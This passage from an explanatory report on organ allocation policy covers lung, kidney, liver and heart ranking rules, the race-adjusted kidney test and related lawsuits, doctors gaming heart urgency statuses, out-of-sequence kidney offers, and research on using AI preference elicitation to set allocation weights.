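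Judging by total deaths alone, the new rule seemed to be working well. In its first six months, the number of patients who died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 111 to 82. This 26% fall was smaller than the roughly 40% drop in deaths that Valapour and colleagues had forecast for the adopted weights, though the two figures cover different periods and measure slightly different outcomes. The number of transplants had also risen, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to the new ranking. The forecast came from the simulations with the missing screen, and the journal published a correction in 2024.

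The fix also narrowed the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter patients, although nobody had changed the points for height. Before the fix, a patient 175 cm tall got a transplant at 1.65 times the rate of a similar patient 160 cm tall. Afterwards the ratio was 1.42. A change to one attribute in a weighted sum can just as easily widen a gap in another.

### Why the repair was quick

The committee had worried about type O patients before the launch, so it included transplants by blood type in its monitoring plan. It also had a forecast to compare the results with. When the number of type O transplants fell instead of rising, SRTR had a specific discrepancy to explain.

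The group was also large enough for the problem to show up early. Given the number of transplants, chance would typically shift the type O share by about 2.6 percentage points from one three-month period to the next, but the share fell by more than 10. If the fall was that large from the start, one month of data would have given a fairly strong warning.

The repair was easy. The committee had to change three numbers in a table, and hospitals didn't need to enter any new data. No one had to settle a dispute about values either, because helping hard-to-match patients was already a stated goal. In contrast, NHSBT took nearly three years to correct the UK liver score's treatment of cancer patients, partly because it had to decide what share of livers those patients should get.

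### An untested change to UK liver offers

The lung simulation tested the wrong rule, and in the UK a change to liver offers went live without any test. On 11 September 2019, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) introduced updated kidney and pancreas schemes and unintentionally changed the liver scheme at the same time. The change altered how many patients on the ordinary adult list appeared by name when the software matched a liver. NHSBT removed it on 19 September.

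Simulating the kidney scheme would not have caught this, because the fault was in a part of the software that nobody meant to change. A suitable test would have run data from past liver donors through the software before and after the update. Since the update was for other organs, the two sets of liver rankings should have been identical.

NHSBT could also fix the problem by going back to the previous version. This was not an easy option for the lung committee, because restoring the old rule would have brought back the hard boundaries.

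### Race in the kidney function test

Accurate software can still produce an unfair ranking if the numbers hospitals enter are wrong. Doctors use creatinine, a waste compound in the blood, to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. In 1999, researchers modified the eGFR equation to raise Black patients' results. They relied on some studies with few Black participants and a false theory about creatinine levels, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

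Kidney patients on the list can start accruing waiting time before dialysis if their eGFR falls to 20. The complaint in *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center* (2024), filed in the US District Court for the Central District of California, puts the eGFR adjustment at 16–18%. A Tennessee case, *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2025), concerns an eGFR multiplier of about 1.21.

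Suppose a Black patient and a white patient have the same blood results and an unadjusted eGFR of 19. The white patient qualifies because the cutoff is 20, but the Black patient doesn't, because their reported figure is 19 × 1.21, or about 23. The Black patient's unadjusted eGFR has to fall to 20 ÷ 1.21, or about 16.5, before their waiting time starts. If both patients lose two units a year, the Black patient's waiting time starts about 21 months later. With a multiplier of 1.16, the delay is about 17 months.

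Each year of waiting is worth a point in the kidney ranking, so the delay put Black patients behind others with equally damaged kidneys. Patients who reached dialysis before their adjusted eGFR fell to 20 got no credit for the time before dialysis.

An audit of the matching software would have found no rule that treated Black patients differently, because the race adjustment happened in the laboratory result. David Jones, a Harvard professor who studies the culture of medicine, told The Markup (*Is the patient Black?*, 2025) that many race-adjusted tools began as well-intentioned efforts to personalise care for Black patients, but people did not check carefully enough how they worked in practice. The Markup also describes a common lung function test whose race adjustment makes it harder for Black patients to join the transplant list.

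### Giving back waiting time

The OPTN banned race-adjusted eGFR for its purposes on 27 July 2022. The ban applied only to new calculations, so it did not restore the waiting time Black patients had already lost. A second policy, which took effect on 5 January 2023, gave kidney programmes until 3 January 2024 to notify their patients, search the whole waiting list for people who had qualified earlier, and ask for their waiting time to be backdated. Poff (2025) notes in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* that hospitals must still do this for new patients.

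HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports, from research led by Rohan Khazanchi, that 21,119 patients had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting-time credit by June 2025, and 51,061 years in total. Of these patients, 7,484 had received a kidney, though many of them might have received one without the credit. Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then slowly declined.

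The rate for other patients did not change significantly. L. Ebony Boulware, who was not involved in the research, wrote that this suggests the policy did not harm people of other races. The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. If the number of kidneys had stayed the same, the gain for Black patients, who were 31% of the candidates, would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for everyone else, a drop small enough to be hard to detect. The overall transplant rate was also rising during the study, so other patients may have gained slightly less than they otherwise would have.

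Fewer than one in three Black candidates received extra waiting time. Some had first learned of their kidney disease when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier period to add, and others lacked records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes 274 eligible patients at one hospital. Staff obtained extra time for 109 of them. Of the rest, 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results, 26 already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died.

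Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some centres may also have had more resources to search for old tests, which could be in another health system in a different part of the country. In June 2025 the OPTN's minority affairs committee asked the board to require each hospital to write down which sources it would search. Hospitals would also have to tell every patient whether they had found evidence. They would have 10 business days after hearing from the OPTN to tell the patient whether it had restored any waiting time.

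### The lawsuits

At least 10 people have sued UNOS since 2023, according to Word In Black's *Ending Race-Based Test Helps Black Kidney Patients* (2026). One of them, Anthony Randall, says that Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, called him in for a kidney in December 2022. He waited 17 hours, ready for surgery, before learning that the kidney had gone to someone else. Randall says in his complaint that he would have received a kidney by then if he had been credited with all his waiting time.

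Randall got a transplant after he sued, so in March 2024 the judge dismissed his request for an order against UNOS and the hospital. She let him keep seeking damages from UNOS under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal financial assistance, and under a California civil rights law. In February 2026 she was considering whether the case could proceed as a class action on behalf of other patients, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

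Dexter Welch's case went differently. Vanderbilt University Medical Center found a 2011 test that qualified him for the list, and UNOS gave him back 2,417 days of waiting time, more than six and a half years. In February 2025 the Tennessee court rejected his Title VI claim against UNOS because it considered UNOS's federal money to be payment under a contract, not assistance. The court allowed his discrimination claims against the hospital and a state-law claim against UNOS to proceed. A year later, a federal judge in Georgia let another patient's Title VI claim against UNOS go ahead, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*.

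UNOS has also asked to be dismissed from a proposed class action, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate kidney function (*Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*, Law360). Whatever the argument's legal merits, the rule did have a gap, because the OPTN had set an exact kidney function threshold of 20 without specifying how to calculate it. The 2022 ban partly filled this gap.

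### Women's liver scores

Creatinine also caused a problem in the US liver urgency score, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which uses blood results to predict who will die soonest. Muscle produces creatinine, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman's result can look healthier than a man's even when their kidneys work equally well.

The original MELD formula included 9.57 × ln(creatinine). If a man and a woman with equal kidney function had creatinine levels of 1.5 and 1.2, the woman would score about 2.1 points lower on a scale that runs from 6 to 40. MELD 3.0, which the OPTN introduced in July 2023, adds 1.33 points for women, among other changes.

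Within about a year, the OPTN banned an adjustment for race and added one for sex. The two decisions are consistent because the race adjustment was based on a false theory and hid need, while the sex adjustment corrects for need that the old score missed. The sex adjustment is still based on an average, so it will be too large for some women and too small for others.

### What to monitor and when to act

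The lung committee monitored blood type because the rule awarded points for it. But a rule can also disadvantage a group it doesn't mention, as happened to Black kidney patients. Counting transplants among people on the waiting list would have shown only part of their loss, because some had not yet joined it. A fuller check would start with everyone whose kidneys are failing and compare how long each group takes to be referred, listed and given a transplant.

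Harm to small groups takes longer to detect from transplant counts. Type AB patients received about 73 lung transplants in the 201 days before the fix. If that number fell by a fifth, the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance after six months. Inspecting the rankings themselves helps for such groups, since a replay can show that patients have moved down the list before there are enough transplants to confirm the effect.

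Swanner's monitoring plan for the new blood type points lists nine measures but no level at which the committee must act. A fixed trigger would make bad results harder to explain away. But nine measures for four blood types make 36 comparisons, and at the usual 5% significance threshold, about two of them would look alarming by chance. A trigger that requires an investigation by a certain date would therefore be safer than one that changes the rule automatically.

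### Whether to make up for past harm

The OPTN gave type O lung patients no extra points for the months they had lost. This is easier to defend for lungs than it would be for kidneys. Lung and liver scores mostly reflect a patient's current condition, so correcting the formula immediately improves the position of those still waiting. Kidney priority depends partly on accumulated waiting time, so if the OPTN had only banned the race adjustment, a kidney patient who had lost two years would have remained two years behind.

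Restoring that time moves other patients down the list, though they did nothing wrong. The best reply is that they were ahead only because the test had understated someone else's illness. A more serious weakness is that the remedy requires old records, which people who had little medical care are least likely to have. Giving a standard credit to everyone without records would reach more of these patients, but would also benefit some who had lost no waiting time.

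Waiting time can't help people who died, became too ill for surgery or never joined the list. Jazmin Evans told The Markup that some of those affected "will probably never know this happened to them". People who have already had a transplant after extra years on dialysis can't use the time either, so Randall's claim is now about money.

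## How people act around the rule

Most patients referred for a kidney transplant never join the waiting list, so no correction to the ranking can help them. The ranking also relies on facts that hospitals can influence through the treatments they choose. And the ranking has no effect when the organisation holding an organ offers it in a different order.

### Who reaches the list

Donnelly, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Kidney Transplantation in US*, followed 720,348 adults referred for a kidney transplant between 2014 and 2025. Of these, 48% started a transplant centre's evaluation, 19% joined the waiting list and 10% received a kidney. Some people referred late in the period had probably not finished the process, so the final shares may be somewhat higher. The records cover more than a third of US transplant centres, according to NYU Langone Health's *Reducing Barriers in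 the Evaluation Process May Improve Access to Lifesaving Procedures*.

The evaluation can include blood tests, chest imaging and cancer screening. Patients often make several visits over months while attending dialysis every week. Patients who started the evaluation typically did so two months after referral, and those who reached the list took another four months.

People with severe obesity were 30% less likely than others to start an evaluation, and people who had never married were 6% less likely. Rural patients were only 2% less likely, and the margin of error included zero. NYU Langone Health also reports that older and poorer patients, people whose first language was Spanish, and those at small or Southern centres were especially unlikely to progress.

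Some of these people should not have had a transplant, because surgery would have been too dangerous or they did not want it. At centres that recorded why patients did not reach evaluation, 18% of the reasons were that the patient did not meet the criteria, 13% were the patient's own decision and 4% were death. But in 12% of cases the centre could not contact the patient, and in 7% the obstacle was money or insurance, neither of which indicates whether a transplant would have helped.

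Many others never get a referral. In January 2025 the American Society of Nephrology told federal officials that more than 500,000 people were on dialysis and fewer than a fifth of them were active on the waiting list. It cited a study in which fewer than half of dialysis patients under 40 with no other major illness were listed. At the time there were no national data on the step at which people dropped out. Regenstrief Institute's *First E-STAR annual report offers unprecedented view of early access* (2026) describes a new registry report on referral, evaluation and listing, which should start to fill that gap.

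A formula can be fair to everyone on the list and still produce an unfair result. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 equally ill people. Hospitals list 400 from the first group and 200 from the second, and 300 kidneys are available. A fair formula gives every listed patient a 50% chance, so the first group gets 200 kidneys and the second gets 100. An audit of the ranking would find nothing wrong, but an ill person in the first group has a 20% chance of a transplant, while an ill person in the second has a 10% chance.

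If the formula equalised the groups by giving each 150 kidneys, listed patients in the second group would have a 75% chance of a transplant, compared with 37.5% for equally ill patients in the first. That would be unfair to the first group's patients and wouldn't help the 800 people in the second group who were never listed. The remedy has to come earlier, in referral and evaluation.

Transplant centres have reasons to be selective about which patients they list. SRTR rates each centre on deaths on its waiting list, how quickly it transplants patients and whether the organs still work after a year. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patient the centre never lists cannot lower any of these ratings, and regulators do not see the decision. Centres can also remove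 patients from the list. About 20% of US heart candidates between 2010 and 2024 left it for reasons other than a transplant or death. Centres described more than a third of them as too sick and gave "Other" as the reason for nearly another third, so outsiders can't tell whether those removals were justified.

Patients with money can join the transplant waiting list at more than one centre. About 2.16% of heart candidates did this, and 80% of them received a transplant, compared with 73% of the rest. Their centres were on average 379 nautical miles apart, which is practical only for someone who can travel quickly when a heart becomes available.

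### The heart rule of 2018

On 18 October 2018 the OPTN replaced its three urgency levels for adult heart patients with six, called statuses, with status 1 the most urgent. A patient's status depends partly on the treatment they are receiving, on the theory that doctors use the most intensive treatments for the sickest people. Patients with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a temporary device that inflates and deflates in the main artery to help the heart, can qualify for status 2. Patients with a durable implanted pump generally get status 4, a lower priority than they had before.

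In June 2018, the OPTN's ethics committee warned in *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* that doctors could raise a patient's priority by choosing a more aggressive treatment than the patient needed. The committee noted that when the old heart allocation rule gave higher priority to patients with catheters in the lung artery, use of those catheters soon increased. It also said that nobody had measured how common such manipulation was.

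Balloon pumps and exceptions both became much more common after the new rule took effect.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recipients who had a balloon pump while waiting | 7.0% | 24.9% |
| High-urgency candidates with a balloon pump | 12% | 42% |
| Exception requests on the waiting list | 3.4% | 17.8% |
| Heart recipients with an exception | 10% | 32% |

The first row comes from a study of patients who received hearts between 2013 and 2019, which Anagnostides and colleagues cite. The row overstates the change in doctors' behaviour. The new rule moved patients with balloon pumps up the list, so their share of transplants would have risen even if doctors had used no more pumps than before.

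The second row has a similar problem. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compares high-urgency patients listed from July 2014 to July 2018 with those listed from January 2019 to January 2023, leaving out patients on machines that take over the work of the heart and lungs. But the new rule changed who counted as high-urgency, so the two groups are not quite alike.

New listings are better evidence of how doctors behaved, because they come before the ranking has had any effect. Ran, Chung and Anderson (2021), in *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy*, report that centres listed significantly more candidates with mechanical support at statuses 1 and 2 than expected. So doctors did change their behaviour, although by less than the first two rows suggest.

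### Strategy or good medicine

Doctors may have had reasons to switch to balloon pumps other than gaming the rule. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review of the evidence, notes that the pumps are easy to use, and that patients can walk and exercise while they wait if the pump is inserted through an artery near the shoulder. The typical wait for high-urgency patients also fell from 71 days to 19, and a temporary device makes more sense for a shorter wait.

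Some of the extra use is harder to explain this way. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* examines patients with congenital heart disease and two conditions in which the heart muscle is stiff or thickened. Most joined the list at the fourth level of urgency but tended to be at the second by the time of their transplant. They seem to have moved up mainly because they received balloon pumps, although such devices do not generally help people with these diseases.

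Cardiovascular Business' *JACC study* describes research that found more potential overtreatment under the old heart rule where more transplant centres competed. This also suggests strategic behaviour, since a patient's medical needs should not depend on how many centres are nearby. Adjusting for differences between patients did not reduce the variation between centres. Candidates at the most aggressive centres waited a median of 146 days for a heart, compared with 412 at the least aggressive, and more of them survived. A doctor who refused to overtreat therefore put their own patients at a disadvantage.

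If two patients are competing for one heart and only one doctor inserts a balloon pump, that doctor's patient moves ahead. If both doctors do, the order stays the same, but both patients now risk bleeding or losing blood supply to abdominal organs. OPTN treats the practice as a breach of fairness, but accepts that doctors have a strong duty to the patient in front of them and recommends safeguards rather than relying on doctors' restraint.

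Many of these decisions probably involved both motives. A balloon pump gives a patient status 2, while an implanted pump gives status 4. When either would be a reasonable treatment, the doctor can choose the balloon pump without lying or giving bad care. There is stronger evidence that many doctors responded to the rule than that many were dishonest.

The rule may still have worked despite this response. In the comparison of high-urgency patients, deaths on the waiting list fell from 19% to 7%, while survival three years after a transplant barely changed, from 86% to 85%. Faster transplants probably account for part of the fall in deaths. But if doctors moved patients who were less ill into the top groups, the death rate there would also have fallen, even without better care.

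### What exceptions correct

An exception lets a hospital argue that a patient who doesn't meet the written criteria for a higher status is as urgent as patients at that status. The 2018 rule was partly meant to make exceptions less common, but the share of recipients who had one more than tripled.

Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023), in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*, tested whether these patients were as ill as their status implied. They followed 17,116 adults who joined the list between November 2018 and December 2022, and tracked changes in their status. The table shows the risk of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant, relative to status 6 patients, whose risk is set to 1.

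| Status | Met the written criteria | Had an exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

At statuses 1 and 2, patients with exceptions were about a quarter less likely to die than those who met the criteria, but they were at far higher risk than patients at the next status down. At statuses 3 and 4, patients with exceptions were at higher risk than those who met the criteria. Coemans and colleagues conclude that high-priority exceptions are placed correctly on average.

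Exceptions also go to patients whom the criteria fit badly. Among patients who started at status 3, 12% of those with an exception had congenital heart disease, compared with 1% of those who met the criteria. Without exceptions, the rule would have ranked many of these patients too low.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Some patients who met the criteria may have done so through unnecessary treatment. They would be healthier than their status suggests, which would make the exceptions look better by comparison. An average can also hide weak requests among strong ones.

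### Who reviews the requests

Regional boards of transplant professionals review heart exceptions, but the patient gets the higher status as soon as the hospital applies. In *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) studied 21,596 applications from October 2018 to the end of 2023. The boards approved 96.9% of them. An application typically took three days to reach a board, and by then 2,087 of the 8,269 patients with exceptions, about a quarter, had already received a heart.

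A board later rejected the exception requests of 115 of these recipients. By a conservative estimate, those 115 had gone ahead of 7,381 candidates who could have been offered the same hearts. Of the candidates they passed, 1.6% died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks. The exceptions did not necessarily cause all of these outcomes, since 115 hearts could have gone to at most 115 of the people waiting.

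A high approval rate could mean that hospitals send only strong cases or that boards rarely scrutinise requests. The share of candidates with an exception request ranged from 0% to 100% across hospitals, with a median of 25%, which suggests that the decision to apply matters more than the review. When boards approve nearly everything, a patient whose hospital seldom requests exceptions is at a disadvantage to an equally ill patient whose hospital requests them routinely.

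The evidence for unequal use of exceptions is mainly about which hospital a patient attends. This inequality does not clearly follow race. In the data from Coemans and colleagues, Black and Hispanic patients made up a larger share of those who started at status 1 through an exception than of those who met the criteria.

For livers, by contrast, a single national board has reviewed US exception requests since May 2019. It decides before the patient gains any priority, and it publishes guidance on what it will accept. Ahn and colleagues report that after the change, approval rates fell significantly and decisions came faster, with no effect on deaths on the waiting list. They want a national board for adult hearts too. The introduction of one for children's hearts coincided with less variation between centres.

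Urgent review can be quick, which matters for patients who could die waiting for a committee. Few heart patients died or deteriorated before their applications arrived. In the UK, a national panel hears appeals for liver patients who do not meet the criteria for joining the list, and centres must respond to the most urgent appeals within 12 hours. The hospital that makes the appeal has no vote. The panel approved 86% of 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020, including 93% of the most urgent adult cases and 80% of the others. The two countries' rates aren't directly comparable, because the UK panel decides who can join the list, and patients already on it have had no way to appeal against their score.

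### Skipping the list

A patient may never get the offer even if a hospital has listed and ranked them correctly. In out-of-sequence allocation, an organ procurement organisation stops working down the match run and offers the organ to a centre it expects to accept. For kidneys, that centre can then choose any of its own patients. The centres it skipped may never learn that a kidney was available.

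Allocating organs out of sequence was meant to be a rare way of saving an organ that would otherwise go to waste. About one in 45 transplanted organs was allocated this way in 2018, and nearly one in five in 2024, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*. In *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) counted 328 such kidney transplants in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of that year's deceased-donor kidney transplants.

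Procurement organisations also began to skip people much earlier in the match run. They typically first left its order at the 466th patient in 2020 and at the 29th in 2024.

Procurement organisations have practical reasons for offering kidneys out of order. Kidneys deteriorate on ice while one centre after another refuses them, and the 250-mile circles introduced in 2021 increased the number of centres to contact. The organisations were also recovering more kidneys from older donors and from donors whose hearts had stopped, which are harder to place. Some centres say they will accept kidneys that in practice they always refuse.

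Federal regulators changed the incentives at about the same time. Under a rule completed in 2020 and 2021, procurement organisations must meet performance standards to keep their contracts, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026) explains in arguing for strict enforcement. One measure is how many of the organs they recover end up in patients. A kidney counts the same whether it goes to the first patient on the list or the thousandth, so skipping the list does not lower the organisation's score on this measure and saves it work. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* notes that researchers have blamed both the circles and the new measures for the rise in out-of-sequence allocation. The effects of the two changes are hard to separate because they came so close together, and the rise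 had started in 2019, before either.

### Two kidneys from the same donor

Skipping the list would be easier to defend if procurement organisations did it only for poor kidneys. To test whether this was the case, Yu and colleagues looked at 4,313 donors who each had one kidney go to a patient in the normal order and the other out of sequence. The two kidneys from each donor had the same age and medical history. The table gives the medians for list position, time on dialysis and time on ice.

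| | Kidney offered in order | Kidney offered out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's position on the match run | 9 | 462 |
| Years on dialysis, if any | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Recipients not yet on dialysis | 10% | 17% |
| Black recipients | 40% | 32% |
| Women | 43% | 34% |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23% | 29% |
| Hours on ice | 19.4 | 24.1 |

The patients who gained from skipping were more often white or Asian, male and privately insured, and had spent less time on dialysis. This is partly because kidney patients move up the list mainly by waiting, so those hundreds of places down have usually waited less. People with good insurance and education are also more likely to join the list before they need dialysis, and without skipping they would normally have to wait their turn.

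The second kidney did not reach its recipient faster, and only 14% went to the centre that had just accepted the first. Patients and kidneys survived about equally well on both routes. Poor quality or lack of time is therefore unlikely to explain most of these cases.

Some of the kidneys that went out of sequence may still have done so for good reasons. The national data do not record damage to one kidney, and a centre willing to take one risky kidney may not want two. Right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to attach, made up 58% of the out-of-sequence kidneys. That figure should have been close to 50% if the choice had nothing to do with the organ.

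It is unclear how many organs the practice saved. Yu and colleagues included only transplanted kidneys, so their data can't show how many would otherwise have been discarded. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that discards rose during the same years, but that could be because procurement organisations were recovering more hard-to-use organs, and discards might have risen further without the practice. *Fixing a Mismatch* argues that proper out-of-sequence allocation is essential for saving organs at risk.

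Federal officials began to scrutinise out-of-sequence allocation in 2025, and by early 2026 the share of organs allocated this way had fallen from 20% to 9%, according to Anagnostides and colleagues. The quick fall suggests that many of the earlier cases were a matter of choice. If discards of similar kidneys did not rise as the practice declined, most of the skipping was unnecessary. Researchers testing this would need to check the records carefully, though, because procurement organisations have used several codes and free-text notes for these offers, and some of the fall could be a change in reporting.

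### When a measure brings a reward

Balloon pump use, centre ratings and counts of transplanted organs were each a reasonable sign of something officials cared about until people's interests came to depend on them. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Boston's school lists likewise stopped being a reliable sign of what families wanted when families had to hide their true first choices to get a good place.

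Computer scientists study a version of the problem called strategic classification. Suppose a patient needs 70 points of urgency for high priority, and doctors can add points through extra treatment. Each added point increases the risk to the patient, and doctors will accept the risk of up to 15 points to get high priority. Every patient with a true urgency of 55 or more can then reach 70. The OPTN could raise the cutoff to 85, which would again limit high priority to patients whose true urgency is 70 or more. But a patient with a true urgency of 75 would then need unnecessary treatment to get high priority, and would miss out if the doctor was honest and refused to provide it.

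Rules work better when they use facts that are hard to alter. The liver rule once gave priority to patients in intensive care, and areas with more competing centres put more patients there than their illness justified. The MELD score removed that incentive by using blood results instead. For hearts, Ahn and colleagues favour a new risk score that ignores the choice of treatment and ranks patients' risk of death more accurately than the six statuses. But treatment sometimes does show how ill someone is, so a score that ignores it will need exceptions for patients whose illness the other facts don't fully show.

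A continuous score also removes the large reward for just crossing a threshold. A slightly more intensive treatment that adds only slightly more priority is less often worth the risk. But doctors can still influence the score's inputs, so some of the incentive remains.

Anagnostides and colleagues also recommend random audits, with penalties for hospitals that can't justify using a device. If only one case in 20 is audited, the penalty would have to be more than 20 times what a hospital gains from one successful manipulation. A penalty that large could discourage doctors from using a device on a patient who needs it, so auditors would have to allow for reasonable disagreement.

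One proposal for out-of-sequence offers would replace the procurement organisation's discretion with a fixed trigger, such as a set number of hours on ice, after which the organ is offered to every centre within a set distance. Skipped centres would then know about the organ, and favouritism would be harder. But people can manipulate a time limit too. OPTN describes a scheme in which a hospital gets a liver for a very sick patient, holds it until it has been on ice too long to go elsewhere, and gives it to one of its own healthier patients. The trigger would therefore need to count only delays that the procurement organisation could not have avoided.

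*Fixing a Mismatch* suggests writing the common shortcut into the rule by giving older local patients priority for older kidneys. Procurement organisations could then place those kidneys quickly without skipping anyone. This change would make the choice of who benefits public again and revive the argument about age that delayed the kidney rule for years.

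## Learning the objective from people with AI

The OPTN's lung committee chose its weights using a survey, simulations and extensive debate. AI researchers have tried to learn such weights more directly by showing people pairs of options, recording which one each person picks, and fitting a model that reproduces the choices. The model can then rank cases that nobody has judged. This is a form of preference elicitation, which means learning what people value by asking them structured questions.

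### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but is not a match. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can swap donors, or three or four pairs can exchange donors in a cycle. Software searches the pool for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets often tie. For example, suppose one patient with blood type A has a type B donor, and two type B patients each have a type A donor. Only one of the type B patients can swap with the first pair, and standard software picks between them arbitrarily.

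Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, set out to break such ties using the public's values. They recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked each to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy should consider and four that it should not. Eighty people wanted age considered and 10 wanted it ignored, but the instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised the first number. Health linked to behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came second (53 to 5), and other health problems came third (44 to 9). The researchers kept these three attributes and dropped the rest, including whether a patient has dependants.

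They then gave each attribute two possible values, which makes eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. Another 289 people chose between the patients in every pair, taking seven minutes on average. To turn the 8,092 choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile a score p and assumes that:

chance that a respondent picks profile i over profile j = pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

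The fitted scores are the ones that best reproduce the choices, with the top profile set to 1.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
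| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The model predicts that 1 ÷ 1.236, or about 81%, of respondents would pick the first patient over the second. The scores measure how reliably people agree on a choice, so a profile that everyone slightly preferred would get an enormous score. The first patient's score is about four times the second's, but this doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important.

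Partly for this reason, Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then solves the problem again to find the highest total score among the solutions with that many transplants, so favouring a patient never reduces the number of transplants.

In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, patients with the top profile were matched nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made hardly any difference.

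Freedman and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange. The respondents may not have been representative, and they had no expert advice on matters such as the prognosis for skin cancer in remission.

The first survey also selected attributes by popularity, which is a weak test of whether a public body may use them. The resulting scores rank a 30-year-old who drank heavily above a 70-year-old who hardly drank. The OPTN had already dropped a plan to match kidneys to recipients by age because of a law against age discrimination.

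### Answers that change

Fitting a model to one round of answers assumes people would give the same answers again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested this with 404 people who each completed at least three sessions, up to three days apart. In every session, participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients described by eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add and the number of past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in each session, with the layout shuffled so people would not recognise them.

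On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were more evenly split. Participants who considered more features also changed their answers more often. A forced choice between two patients therefore gives the least reliable information in difficult cases, where a committee most needs guidance.

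The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. For the 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable, a model trained on their own choices made errors 16 percentage points more often than for the 147 most stable people. In three of four tests, the unstable group's errors also increased with the number of questions since training.

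Some participants relied on fewer features as the study went on. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers better evidence of what they value, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

The study lasted only about two weeks, so it can't show how much moral views change over years. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions, and they may have been less consistent than those who stayed.

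### What people do when they choose

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about how they would decide who gets a kidney. Half used thresholds or otherwise changed how much a feature counted depending on its value. Some ignored certain features to make the comparison manageable, and some gave each patient a point for every feature in their favour.

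A model that gives each feature a fixed weight handles thresholds badly. Suppose someone doesn't mind up to two drinks a day but counts three or more heavily against a patient. A linear model subtracts the same amount for every drink, so it scores a patient who has two drinks lower than one who has none, though this person would treat them the same. It also understates the difference between two drinks and three. A rating scale with a step at three drinks would fix this, but the designers would have to know about the threshold, which they could learn most easily by asking.

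Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. A forced choice records a confident answer and a very uncertain one in the same way. Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with a lot of human oversight. The interviews show kinds of reasoning that a simple model can miss, though 20 interviews can't show how common any of this is among the public.

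### Asking about results instead of patients

Someone who chooses the younger of two patients for a kidney may believe that the young deserve priority, or may only want donated organs to add as many years of life as possible. Someone with the second aim doesn't need to choose between patients, because software can work out which ranking adds the most years. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking people about patients or their attributes confuses means with ends. Dickerson and Sandholm introduced this distinction for kidney exchange in 2015. The criticism also applies to the analytic hierarchy process that the OPTN used for lungs.

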